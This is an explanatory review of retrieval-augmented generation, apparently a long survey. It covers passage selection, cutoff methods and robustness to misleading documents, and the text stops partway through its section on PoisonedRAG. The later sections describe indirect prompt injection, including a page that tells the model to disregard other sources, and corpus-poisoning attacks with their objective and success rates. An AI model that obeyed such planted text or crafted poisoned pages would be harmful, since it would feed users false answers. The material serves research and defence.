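# Retrieval strategies for retrieval-augmented generation and their robustness to misleading documents

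## What does a retrieval-augmented system do, and how can a document mislead it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks through a collection of documents for text related to a question. A language model, a program trained to continue text, then uses the question and the retrieved text to write an answer. The collection may be an encyclopedia, a company's own files or a large part of the web.

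A language model can also answer without documents, using what it learned in training. This parametric knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It stops at the date when training stopped, it leaves out private files, and a reader can't easily trace an answer based on it to a source. A document collection helps with all three problems, and the system's operator can add or delete pages without retraining the model. But the answer then depends on documents that the operator usually did not write.

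*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the design. Its search component came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which had appeared a month earlier. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, the combined system exactly matched the reference answer for 44.5% of questions. The better of two much larger models that answered without documents reached 36.6%.

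RAG is now widely used. Google's guidance for website owners lists it among the techniques behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, which generate answers in its search engine. AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* relays a company figure of more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews. Businesses also use RAG on their own records. ServiceNow's *AI Search RAG (Retrieval-Augmented Generation)* describes one such product for workplace search.

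### One question through the pipeline

In an invented example, someone asks when the Ostrel Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1931, and the collection contains eight passages related to the question.

Before it receives a question, the system splits its documents into passages, which it indexes and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million blocks of 100 words. Karpukhin and colleagues used the same scheme and also put the article's title in front of each block, which identifies the subject even when the sentence that names the bridge and the sentence that gives the year fall in different blocks. They also tried natural paragraphs, but fixed-length blocks worked better.

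A trained model called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoders of 2020 produced 768 numbers per passage. BGE-M3, which *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) uses as a baseline, produces 1,024. Training arranges the vectors so that texts with related meanings lie close together even when they share few words. For example, Karpukhin and colleagues describe a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a good encoder places near a passage about the "villain" Sauron.

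When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector as well and compares it with every stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity. Writing v(q) for the vector of question q and v(p) for the vector of passage p:

s(q, p) = v(q) · v(p) / (|v(q)| × |v(p)|)

The numerator is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists), and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so cosine similarity equals the dot product.

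The component that does this scoring is the retriever. For the bridge question it returns these scores:

| Passage | Similarity | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | Local history: the bridge opened in 1931 |
| B | 0.84 | Planted page: the bridge opened in 1937 |
| C | 0.83 | Engineering survey: the bridge opened in 1931 |
| D | 0.61 | The bridge's length and materials |
| E | 0.58 | A repainting of the bridge |
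| F | 0.57 | The career of its engineer |
| G | 0.55 | The ferry that ran before it |
| H | 0.54 | Another bridge further upstream |

The standard selection rule is top-k retrieval, which takes the k passages with the highest scores and uses the same k for every question:

R_k(q) = the k passages p with the highest s(q, p)

With k = 3 the system selects A, B and C. With k = 5 it adds D and E.

Many systems put a reranker after the retriever. The reranker is a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the retriever's candidates. The retriever instead compares vectors computed separately for the question and each passage. Karpukhin and colleagues explain that this separation lets the system prepare millions of passages in advance. A reranker can't process passages before it has the question, so it is only used on a shortlist.

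The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. In the 2020 design the generator read one passage at a time, and the system added up the results, weighting each passage by its retrieval score:

P(y | q) ≈ Σ P(p | q) × P(y | q, p), summed over the top k passages

Here y is a possible answer, and P(p | q) is proportional to the exponential of the dot product. If the similarities of A, B and C are used in place of the dot products, the weights are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Real dot products spread more widely than cosines, so real weights would be less even. If the generator copies the year from whichever passage it is given, 1931 has a probability of 0.67 and 1937 has 0.33. The formula amounts to a weighted vote in which B counts nearly as much as A.

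In the simpler form that is standard today, described in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the generator receives the question, the whole retrieved set and an instruction prompt, and produces the answer in one go. The model's internal computation, rather than an explicit formula, determines how much each passage and the model's parametric knowledge affect the answer. Parametric knowledge can supply an answer that the passages lack. When no retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right.

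### Why the score cannot separate A from B

Any cutoff low enough to keep C, which scores 0.83, also keeps B, the planted page, which scores 0.84. A cutoff of 0.85 would remove both B and C, and it would work only because A happens to score higher than B. If A and B swapped scores, the same cutoff would keep only the page with the false year.

This problem extends beyond this example. The question contains no year, so nothing in its wording favors 1931 over 1937. A copy of passage A with only the year changed will have a vector close to the original's, and training does little to separate the two. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders to score a passage containing the answer above other passages. Most of those other passages belonged to other questions, and one shared many of the question's words but lacked the answer. Ordinary Wikipedia text seldom includes a near-copy of a passage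 with one fact wrong, so the training data had few examples of that distinction.

Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested the distinction directly. They gave retrievers the opening of a text and four continuations, one true and three with a single small error, and counted how often the true one scored highest. Guessing would give 25%. The retrievers typically scored between 25% and 35%, while the language models they were built from reached 60–70% on the same items. (The language models' choice was the continuation they assigned the highest probability, so the two procedures differ somewhat.) The knowledge was largely present before retrieval training but was not usable afterwards. Rerankers sometimes did better than retrievers but still scored well below their base models.

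When Wu and colleagues enlarged the pool in that experiment from four candidates to a thousand, by adding continuations from other questions, the best retriever's accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%. Blind guessing among a thousand would succeed 0.1% of the time. The retriever was evidently good at finding the right topic, but close to chance at picking the true statement on that topic.

Even meaningless text can score highly. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) built meaningless character strings that on average outscored the best relevant passage in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever.

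### What can be wrong with a document

Documents can let a system down in quite different ways, and only some of them involve bad intent. In terms of the bridge:

- Off the point: D to H resemble the question without helping to answer it. Such passages are distractors. They support no answer, though a stray year in one of them, say the year of the repainting, can still end up in the reply.
- Outdated: a newspaper from 1929 announces that the bridge will open in 1930. The report was accurate when it appeared, and then construction ran late.
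- Mistaken: a guidebook misprints the year. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, has this sort of text in view, plausible and incorrect.
- Selectively framed: a builder's brochure dates the bridge from a ribbon-cutting in 1930 and leaves out that nobody could cross until the next year. Each sentence is true and the reader still comes away with the wrong answer. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) relays a political case from Politico magazine, in which two news researchers describe leading chatbots citing partisan websites that pose as neutral news.
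- Planted with a false claim: someone writes B in order to make the system answer 1937.
- Planted with instructions to the model: a page contains a command to disregard other sources and answer 1937. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The page need not make any false statement about the bridge, so checking its facts would not expose it.

A false passage is any passage that is relevant to the question and supports a wrong answer, whatever its author intended. The misprint and passage B are both false passages, and so is the 1929 newspaper if the model mistakes the announced year for the actual one. A planted document, or poisoned document, is one that an attacker adds to the collection to change answers. The generator receives only text, so an honest error and a planted one can be indistinguishable to it. Unlike someone who makes a misprint, though, an attacker can keep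 adjusting a page until it ranks well and changes the generator's answer ("How does a planted document get retrieved and believed?" covers the methods).

Planting a page can take very little effort. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC technology journalist recounts posting an article on a personal website that ranked its author first among tech reporters at competitive hot-dog eating. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports a more systematic trial in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the tools mostly did not pick up the researchers' posts on other topics.

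That mixed result affects how to read the hot-dog story. A newly invented concept has no other pages to contradict it, and a ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists can't have had many. The attacker in the bridge example has a harder job, because A and C are in the collection too. The section "How often do models adopt a false passage, and how is that measured?" covers how often models adopt the false passage in such a conflict.

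### Describing an attacker

Calling a system "robust to planted documents" means little without specifying the attacker. Security papers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, and access to the parts of the system.

Tran and colleagues classify attacks by goal. Targeted attacks aim to produce a chosen answer to chosen questions, while untargeted attacks degrade answers generally. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the kind of harm. An attack on integrity makes the system output the attacker's content, an attack on availability makes it refuse or fail, and an attack on confidentiality extracts protected documents. Passage B is a targeted attack on integrity.

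Knowledge and access go together, and Tran and colleagues lay them out by component:

| Component | Access | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Insert-only | Add documents, without reading or deleting existing ones |
| Retriever | Black-box | Send questions and see which passages come back |
| Retriever | White-box | Inspect its parameters and internal workings |
| Generator | Black-box | Send questions and read the answers |
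| Generator | White-box | Inspect its parameters and the probability of each output token |

Grey-box attackers have partial access to the system. They may, for instance, tune a document against a substitute retriever and hope that it also works on the real one. White-box access is often realistic, because many systems run on models that anyone can download.

Attackers with the same access to the collection can differ greatly in what they know. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) knows the target questions and adds one document for each, but doesn't know which retriever or generator the victim uses and can't alter existing documents. The attacker in *MIRAGE* (2025) is limited to a single document and doesn't know the users' questions or even their topics. Whoever wrote B resembles the *ToxicRAG* attacker, with the bridge question as the only target.

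Research covers these cases unevenly. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 31 go beyond a fixed set of known targets, but only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers do. Good published results for a defence therefore usually come from tests against an attacker who chose the target questions in advance.

### Basic measures

Five measures recur in the experiments, some for the selected passages and some for the final answer.

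- Recall is the share of all the helpful passages in the collection that the system selected. For the bridge with k = 3 it is 2 out of 2.
- Precision is the share of the selected passages that are helpful, here 2 out of 3.
- Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalisation, which removes differences such as capitals and punctuation.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.8 for this selection; for answers, the same formula runs over the words that the answer and the reference share, so that "in 1931" scores 0.67 against the reference "1931" where EM gives zero.
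- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

Retrieval measures depend on what counts as helpful. An annotator who labels passages by topic alone would accept B, and precision would rise to 1. The top-k accuracy that Karpukhin and colleagues report counts a question as a success if any selected passage contains the answer. By that standard, the bridge question is a success at k = 3, even though the planted page ranks second.

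ASR and accuracy may not add up to 100%, because a system can also decline to answer or give another wrong answer. If an attacker targets 100 questions and the system answers 70 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 20 and declines the other 10, accuracy is 70% and ASR is 20%. A defence that made the system decline all 100 would reduce both ASR and accuracy to zero.

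## How many passages should the system read?

A question about one date, such as the one about the bridge, may need a single passage, while a multi-hop question, which requires combining facts from two or more passages, may need four. Top-k retrieval returns the same number for both. It remains in use because it is simple and fixes in advance how much text the generator has to process. Researchers are still developing methods that use a fixed k. In *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, for example, Gong, Sun and Li (2026) train rerankers to pick the best k candidates, with k set beforehand.

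### What changes as k grows

Raising k only adds passages, so recall can't fall. Precision usually does, because the added passages are the lower-scoring ones. Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, measured both on 20 patients' questions about their own clinical notes. Their unit was the sentence, with up to 54 sentences per case, and the figures below count only the sentences that annotators had marked as essential. (F1 is an average over cases, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

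| k | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 54 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Retrieval F1 hardly changes between k = 10 and k = 54, although the generator receives about five times as much text. F1 fixes the relative penalty for missing a sentence and for including a superfluous one, but the relative harm to the generator's answers may be quite different, so answer quality is a better guide to choosing k.

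Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Ranking to Selection*, varied the number of passages, k, on two sets of multi-hop questions. HotpotQA questions draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSiQue questions chain together two to four simpler ones. Raising k from 2 to 8 improved recall by up to 13% on HotpotQA and 53% on MuSiQue, but the F1 of the answers peaked at k = 5 on HotpotQA and k = 3 on MuSiQue, and then dropped sharply. The MuSiQue peak is a little surprising, since some of its questions need four passages, more than k = 3 provides.

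Meng and colleagues conclude that the best k depends on the question, but their evidence, two datasets with different optima, shows only that it depends on the dataset. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) compares fixed values of k with a k set for each question. It simulates a perfect retriever on MuSiQue that always ranks the helpful passages first and fills any remaining places with distractors. Exact match was 0.481 at k = 5, where the generator had all the evidence it needed plus one to three distractors. It was 0.523 at k = 4, the best fixed setting, and 0.564 when k equalled the number of helpful passages for each question. The evidence was complete both at k = 5 and at the ideal k, so the eight-point gap between those two settings comes from the distractors alone.

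### What distractors do to an answer

Distractors differ a lot in how much harm they do. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

They call a passage hard if this exceeds 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. They then paired one such passage with the passage containing the correct answer, in both orders. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the seven models, went from 81.1% accuracy with the correct passage alone to 80.1% with a weak distractor and 75.2% with a hard one. Falcon-3-3B, one of the smallest, fell from 78.5% to 74.1% and 67.1%. Across the seven models, a single hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points, so size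 helped only somewhat.

In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A language model wrote a distractor saying that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the prompt also contained the correct passage.

Amiraz and colleagues also found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were the most distracting, and that adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect among the top five. This makes sense because a better ranking removes the irrelevant passages that are easy to spot, leaving those that both the retriever and the reranker ranked highly. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues report that more than 60% of questions had at least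 one highly distracting passage in the top ten.

Text unrelated to the question does much less damage. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduces a well-known result in which random documents improved accuracy, but they did so consistently only when the passage with the answer was next to the question. Documents that resembled the question lowered accuracy wherever that passage was, and a single one caused a sharp drop. The size of the loss also depends on the question. In Iratni and colleagues' tests, one distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-hop questions but by about 14% on three-hop and four-hop questions.

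False passages are a problem closely related to distractors. Amiraz and colleagues count a passage as irrelevant if it neither contains nor implies the correct answer, so the planted page B would fall into the same class as the page about repainting. It would probably score close to 1, since a model that reads B is likely to answer 1937. However, the passages they generated present wrong answers as uncertain, false or hypothetical, whereas page B states the wrong year as fact.

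### Does the order of the passages matter?

Language models tend to use text at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than text in between, an effect called "lost in the middle". This is another reason to keep k small, because fewer passages then fall in the middle. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports that moving the answer from first to fifteenth place among 20 documents lowered the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, from 62.8% to 51.3%. Iratni and colleagues found a much smaller effect with only five passages. Exact match was 0.545 with the helpful passages at the beginning, 0.539 in the middle and 0.557 at the end.

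Cuconasu and colleagues doubt that a passage's position in the prompt matters much in practice. Controlled experiments usually move one good passage around among weak ones. In real retrieval, strong distractors also rank near the top, so a position that helps a good passage also helps a distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the net effect was marginal and that deliberate reordering did no better than random shuffling. Iratni and colleagues improved exact match on MuSiQue by moving the best passages to the end of the prompt, but only from 0.199 to 0.202.

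The order of passages in training can complicate this further. *Make Position Uninformative* argues that if a generator is trained on lists in retrieval order, with the hardest distractors first, its best strategy is to discount the early passages, because position carries information. If the distractors are in random order and the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, the best strategy is to ignore position.

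### What no cutoff can repair

Choosing k well only helps if the useful passages are near the top of the list. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a retriever with one vector per text can't always put them there.

Their proof counts possible selections. Suppose a collection has n passages and that for every set of k of them, some question vector scores all k above the rest by a margin of at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. Two question vectors that select different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a space of d dimensions, so the number of sets, written C(n, k), has a ceiling:

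C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, k = 10 requires at least 52 dimensions and k = 1,000 requires at least 3,296. An encoder such as BGE-M3 has 1,024 dimensions, far more than the 52-dimension minimum. The bound alone therefore rules out very little for the few passages that a RAG system normally reads.

The accompanying experiment is more worrying. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents about what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question had two correct documents, and together the questions covered nearly every possible pair from a group of 46. Leading encoders struggled to reach 20% recall even at k = 100. When the collection contained only those 46 documents, the encoders still missed some of the correct ones in their top 20.

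A lack of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers solved the small version with only 12 dimensions by optimizing vectors directly on the test questions. A trained encoder has to work out the vector from the wording of a new question. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), a follow-up that reuses the dataset, describes geometric capacity as only an upper limit on what single-vector retrievers achieve.

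Other designs did better. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, came close to perfect on the original questions, but it lost more than 89% of its score on the small version when synonyms replaced the liked items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, got every question right. A model that reads the candidates together doesn't have to compress each one into a single vector first, and the trained selectors described below rely on this advantage.

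### Cutting where the scores fall

The alternative to a fixed k that takes the least compute is to choose the cutoff from the scores the retriever has already produced. If the helpful passages score high and the rest score low, the sorted scores should show a clear drop, and the system can discard the passages below it.

Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, propose Adaptive-k, which sorts the passages' scores and cuts the list at the largest drop between consecutive scores. That drop sometimes falls between two useless passages near the bottom, where a cut would keep nearly everything, so they search only the top 90% of the list. They also warn that a relevant passage may sit just past the cut.

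Elbow detection looks for the bend where the curve changes from steep to flat. One version tests whether a drop is unusually large compared with the others on the list. For the bridge, the drops between neighboring passages are:

| Between | A–B | B–C | C–D | D–E | E–F | F–G | G–H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Their mean is 0.046 and their standard deviation is 0.071. The z-score of a drop, meaning its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is for the third one:

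z = (0.22 − 0.046) / 0.071 ≈ 2.4

No other drop is above the mean, so a rule that cuts at the first z-score over 2 keeps A, B and C. The threshold has to suit the length of the list. Among seven drops, no z-score can exceed the square root of 6, about 2.45, so a threshold of 3 would never trigger a cut here. Clustering the scores into two groups, each as tight as possible, also selects A, B and C. METEORA, the subject of "Can written reasons select evidence better than similarity scores?", uses an elbow as one of its steps.

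The cutoff removed every distractor but kept the planted page, B, as any cutoff that keeps C must. B now makes up one in three of the passages the generator reads, up from one in eight. Passages that give 1931 as the opening year still outnumber those that give another year by two to one, so the cutoff has neither helped nor harmed the correct answer directly.

Even when no documents are misleading, the simple cutoffs have a mixed record. Chouhan and Gertz compared several on their clinical notes. Their elbow rule reached an F1 of 0.50, the same as a fixed k = 10. Autocut, a rule that stops at the first departure from a steady decline, reached 0.27 because it found only 22% of the essential sentences. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote answers from the selected sentences, the elbow rule scored 0.35 on the overall measure, as did fixed settings of 10, 15 and 20. The organizers' baseline, which gave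 the model every sentence, scored 0.36, but a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful with 20 cases. The elbow rule did save the work of finding a good k by trial, which Chouhan and Gertz stress as its advantage.

### A statistical model of the tail

The cutoff in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), by Song, Fang and colleagues, rests on a model of the useless passages. Song and colleagues treat the scores as a mixture of two groups, relevant passages and noise, and assume that the higher a score is, the more likely it belongs to the first group. Below some rank, nearly everything is noise. The method looks for that rank in four steps:

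1. Rescale the ranks and the scores so that both lie between 0 and 1.
2. Find the knee, the point where the rescaled curve bends, and search only a window around it. With N candidates, the window extends √(N log N) ranks either way.
3. For each possible cutoff in the window, take the scores below it and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use for the extreme ends of data.
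4. Measure the mismatch between the fitted curve and the actual scores, and choose the cutoff where it is smallest.

If relevant passages remain below the cutoff, the tail mixes relevant and irrelevant passages, and the curve fits badly. Once only irrelevant passages remain, the fit improves and stays stable. The method is meant for much longer lists than the one in the bridge example. It requires at least five scores in the tail, so with the example's eight passages it could only test cutoffs after A, B or C.

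As printed, the second step always puts the knee at the first passage. Song and colleagues define the knee as the rank where y − x is largest, with x the rescaled rank and y the rescaled score, but y falls and x rises all the way down the list. The usual definition puts the knee where the curve is farthest from a straight line between its two ends. For the bridge scores, that points to the drop after C. The code may well use this definition.

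Song and colleagues tested the method on WebQuestions, which has single-hop questions, and on two multi-hop sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A passage counted as relevant if it contained the text of the correct answer. They compared it with Adaptive-k, with Self-Route, in which GPT-4o decides, and with Surprise, an older method that fits the same kind of tail over the whole list. The oracle in the last row picks the best cutoff for each question using the correct labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the results, in percent, were:

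| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-k | 44.2 | 64.5 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Self-Route | 49.3 | 82.3 | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| Surprise | 50.8 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Tail-Aware Adaptive-k | 50.6 | 94.3 | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| Oracle | 52.2 | 97.3 | 67.8 | – |

The gain is nearly all in recall, and half of what the method keeps is still irrelevant. The comparison also leaves out a fixed k and keeping every candidate. That omission matters because keeping a whole pool gives an F1 of 66.7% if half of it counts as relevant. Better retrieval scores didn't always lead to better answers. On MuSiQue the method led Self-Route by 8 points of F1, but its answers were right 46.7% of the time, against 48.6% for Self-Route. Averaged over the three datasets, its answers were the most accurate, at 61.6% against 60.4%. The window does make the method fast, at about 4 milliseconds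 instead of 41.

An attacker can exploit the model's assumption that a high score is evidence of relevance. The mixture has no group for passages that are relevant but wrong, so B would belong to the good group.

### Predicting the number from the question

A system can try to predict how many passages it needs from the question instead of the scores. Iratni and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to classify questions as two-hop, three-hop or four-hop, and then retrieved that number of passages. This made the answers worse on MuSiQue. With a vector-based retriever, exact match fell from 0.141 with a fixed k = 5 to 0.124 with the predicted k.

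The classifier's errors explain only part of the loss on MuSiQue. It was right on roughly three-quarters of the questions, and when Iratni and colleagues replaced its predictions with the correct numbers, exact match rose only to 0.128. Knowing that a question needs two passages doesn't help if one of them is ranked fourth, because the system stops reading before it gets there. Precision went up, but the drop in recall outweighed the gain.

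The retriever then fetched five passages, and a 12-billion-parameter language model picked the predicted number from among them. This beat the fixed k with every retriever tested. With the strongest retriever and reranker, exact match on MuSiQue rose from 0.177 to 0.199. When the language model decided for itself how many passages to keep, exact match was 0.171, slightly below the baseline. On MuSiQue, at least, both the number and the choice of passages had to improve to beat the baseline.

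### A selector that decides when to stop

Meng and colleagues train one model to do both jobs. Their Dynamic Passage Selector receives the question and 30 numbered candidates from the retriever, and it writes out the numbers of the passages to keep. It writes them one at a time, so that each choice can take account of the earlier ones, and it stops when it has enough. Writing i₁, i₂, … for the chosen numbers, C for the candidates and S for the selected set, the model assigns S the probability:

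P(S | q, C) = P(i₁ | q, C) × P(i₂ | q, C, i₁) × P(i₃ | q, C, i₁, i₂) × …

An ordinary reranker scores each passage independently. Here, each choice depends on the passages already chosen, so a useful passage can be left out if an earlier one covers the same information, and a seemingly marginal one can be included if it supplies the missing half of a chain of evidence.

The selector is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions with known supporting passages. There were 100,000 from MS MARCO, a collection in which about 95% of the chosen questions need a single passage, 90,000 from HotpotQA, 20,000 from MuSiQue and 5,000 that GPT-4o wrote. An unmodified Qwen2.5-7B then wrote the answers. For the competing rerankers, Meng and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 8 and found that 5 suited most of them. The F1 of the answers, in percent, was:

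| Dataset | Qwen3-reranker-8B | RankingGPT | Dynamic Passage Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| MuSiQue | 22.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.2 | 36.4 | 46.1 |
| Legal | 22.1 | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Computer science | 19.9 | 18.3 | 29.4 |

The abstract's figure of a 30% improvement on MuSiQue is the relative gain over the Qwen3 reranker, which comes to 6.8 points.

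The experiment can't separate the benefit of stopping early from the benefit of a better-trained model, because the trained selector was never made to return exactly five passages. Training has a large effect. Without the multi-hop examples, the selector's F1 on MuSiQue fell to 14.7%, barely above the 14.3% of the same model with no fine-tuning and well below the ordinary rerankers. Two of the five test sets come from the same sources as the training data, which may favor the selector on those two, although its gains on the other three are larger.

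The selector can still choose only from the 30 candidates it receives. If the passage needed for the second step of a question shares no words or ideas with the question, the retriever may never fetch it. Multi-step retrieval, covered in "Can a system select a chain of evidence and keep false links out?", addresses that problem.

### Choosing passages that complement each other

Two passages can both be excellent and still be a poor pair, because they contain the same fact. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OptiSet*, therefore judge sets of passages as wholes. There are a great many sets to judge, since 20 candidates have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets. OptiSet narrows them down in three stages:

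1. Expand: a language model breaks the question into sub-questions or rewords it.
2. Select: for the original question and each sub-question, the model lists the information needed, finds passages that contain it and picks a group that covers it. The system pools the groups.
3. Refine: the model repeats the selection on the pool, this time with only the original question in view, and drops what is redundant.

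This works without any training. To get a faster selector, Jiang and colleagues run the procedure ten times per question and use the results as training data. They score each set by how much it helps the generator produce the known correct answer. With a₁ … a_N as the tokens of that answer, the generator's uncertainty given a set S is:

H(S) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(a_j | q, S, a₁ … a_{j−1})

The score is the change ΔH = H(S) − H(no passages), and a negative value means the set helped. Suppose the generator treats the year 1931 as one token and gives it a probability of 0.2 with no passages and 0.8 with A and C. H falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so ΔH is −1.39. If B alone lowered the probability to 0.05, ΔH would be +1.39. The selector, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, learns to reproduce the best set for each question and to rank the alternatives correctly.

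Jiang and colleagues compared OptiSet with five trained rankers that always selected three passages. They counted an answer as an exact match if it contained the reference answer. OptiSet selected between 2.3 and 2.7 passages on average and had the highest exact match on all four datasets, but often by very little. It scored 38.8% on HotpotQA, against 38.0% for the best competitor, and 25.6% against 24.8% on Bamboogle, a multi-hop set, where the lead was one question out of 125. On MuSiQue, another ranker had a higher F1. OptiSet's exact-match lead over plain top-3 retrieval was larger, at 5.6 points on HotpotQA and 8 on Bamboogle. These results suggest that OptiSet matches good rerankers with about a fifth less text.

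A further analysis supports the idea of complementary passages. In most comparisons with two of the rerankers, OptiSet's passages did not contain the correct answer much more often, and in some they contained it less often, yet the generator's answers improved. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of passages. They also compared OptiSet's sets with one reranker's sets of the same size. OptiSet's sets of two passages were less repetitive on every dataset tested, but for sets of three the difference nearly disappeared. One drawback they mention is that users lose the control over how much text the system reads that a fixed k guarantees.

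The experiments by Chouhan and Gertz, Iratni and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all used ordinary collections, where the danger is too much or too little text, and none included false passages. OptiSet's training signal could in principle teach a selector to avoid pages like B, because such pages make the correct answer less likely. But the training questions come from HotpotQA and the passages from Wikipedia, which offer few such pages to learn from, and the selector has no known answer to compare with when it is in use.

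Selecting a small set may even make a wrong answer more likely. If none of the documents about the bridge is misleading, C only repeats the date in A, and a selector that penalizes repetition is right to drop it. B gives a different year, so the selector could reasonably keep it and return A and B. The generator would then receive one source for each year, instead of two for the year in A and one for the year in B. A selector designed to find the smallest sufficient set could stop after one passage, since one date answers the question, and that passage could be B.

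## How does a planted document get retrieved and believed?

A planted document affects the answer only if the system retrieves it for the target question and the generator then takes its answer from that document rather than the others. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. Later attacks are usually compared with theirs, which is also called PoisonedRAG.

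Both conditions follow from a single objective. Suppose an attacker has M target questions and wants the answer a_i to question q_i. Let D be the existing collection, Γ the set of planted documents, R_k(q, D ∪ Γ) the k passages that the system selects from both together, and G the generator. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises:

(1/M) × Σ 1[ G(q_i, R_k(q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = a_i ], summed over the M questions

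The bracket 1[…] is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate (ASR). Papers also limit the number of planted documents per question, to five in PoisonedRAG's main tests and one in several later attacks.

With one document per question, and assuming the attacker's answer never appears without it, the ASR is a product:

ASR = P(document selected) × P(attacker's answer | document selected)

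A defender can reduce either factor. Separating the factors also shows how much each contributes to an attack's success, since two attacks with the same attack success rate (ASR) may differ in both.

Attackers usually can't solve the full problem. In PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, they can't read the collection or query the retriever or the generator. PoisonedRAG therefore treats the retrieval and generation conditions separately. For the generation condition, it checks that a model gives the attacker's answer when it reads only the planted text. This test is easier than the real task, where the model may also read passages the attacker didn't write.

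### Why the two conditions can conflict

The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so a page that only repeated "When did the Ostrel Bridge open?" would rank very high but give the generator no year to copy. Each sentence that argues for 1937 makes the page more useful to the attacker but may also move its vector away from the question's. A persuasive article written without considering the retriever could therefore rank below A and C.

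Zou and colleagues measured this on 100 target questions from Natural Questions, with a collection of 2.7 million texts. They planted five texts per question. The system read the top five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts selected | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
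| Text tuned only to the generator | 0% | 2% |
| A short false text in ordinary prose | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |

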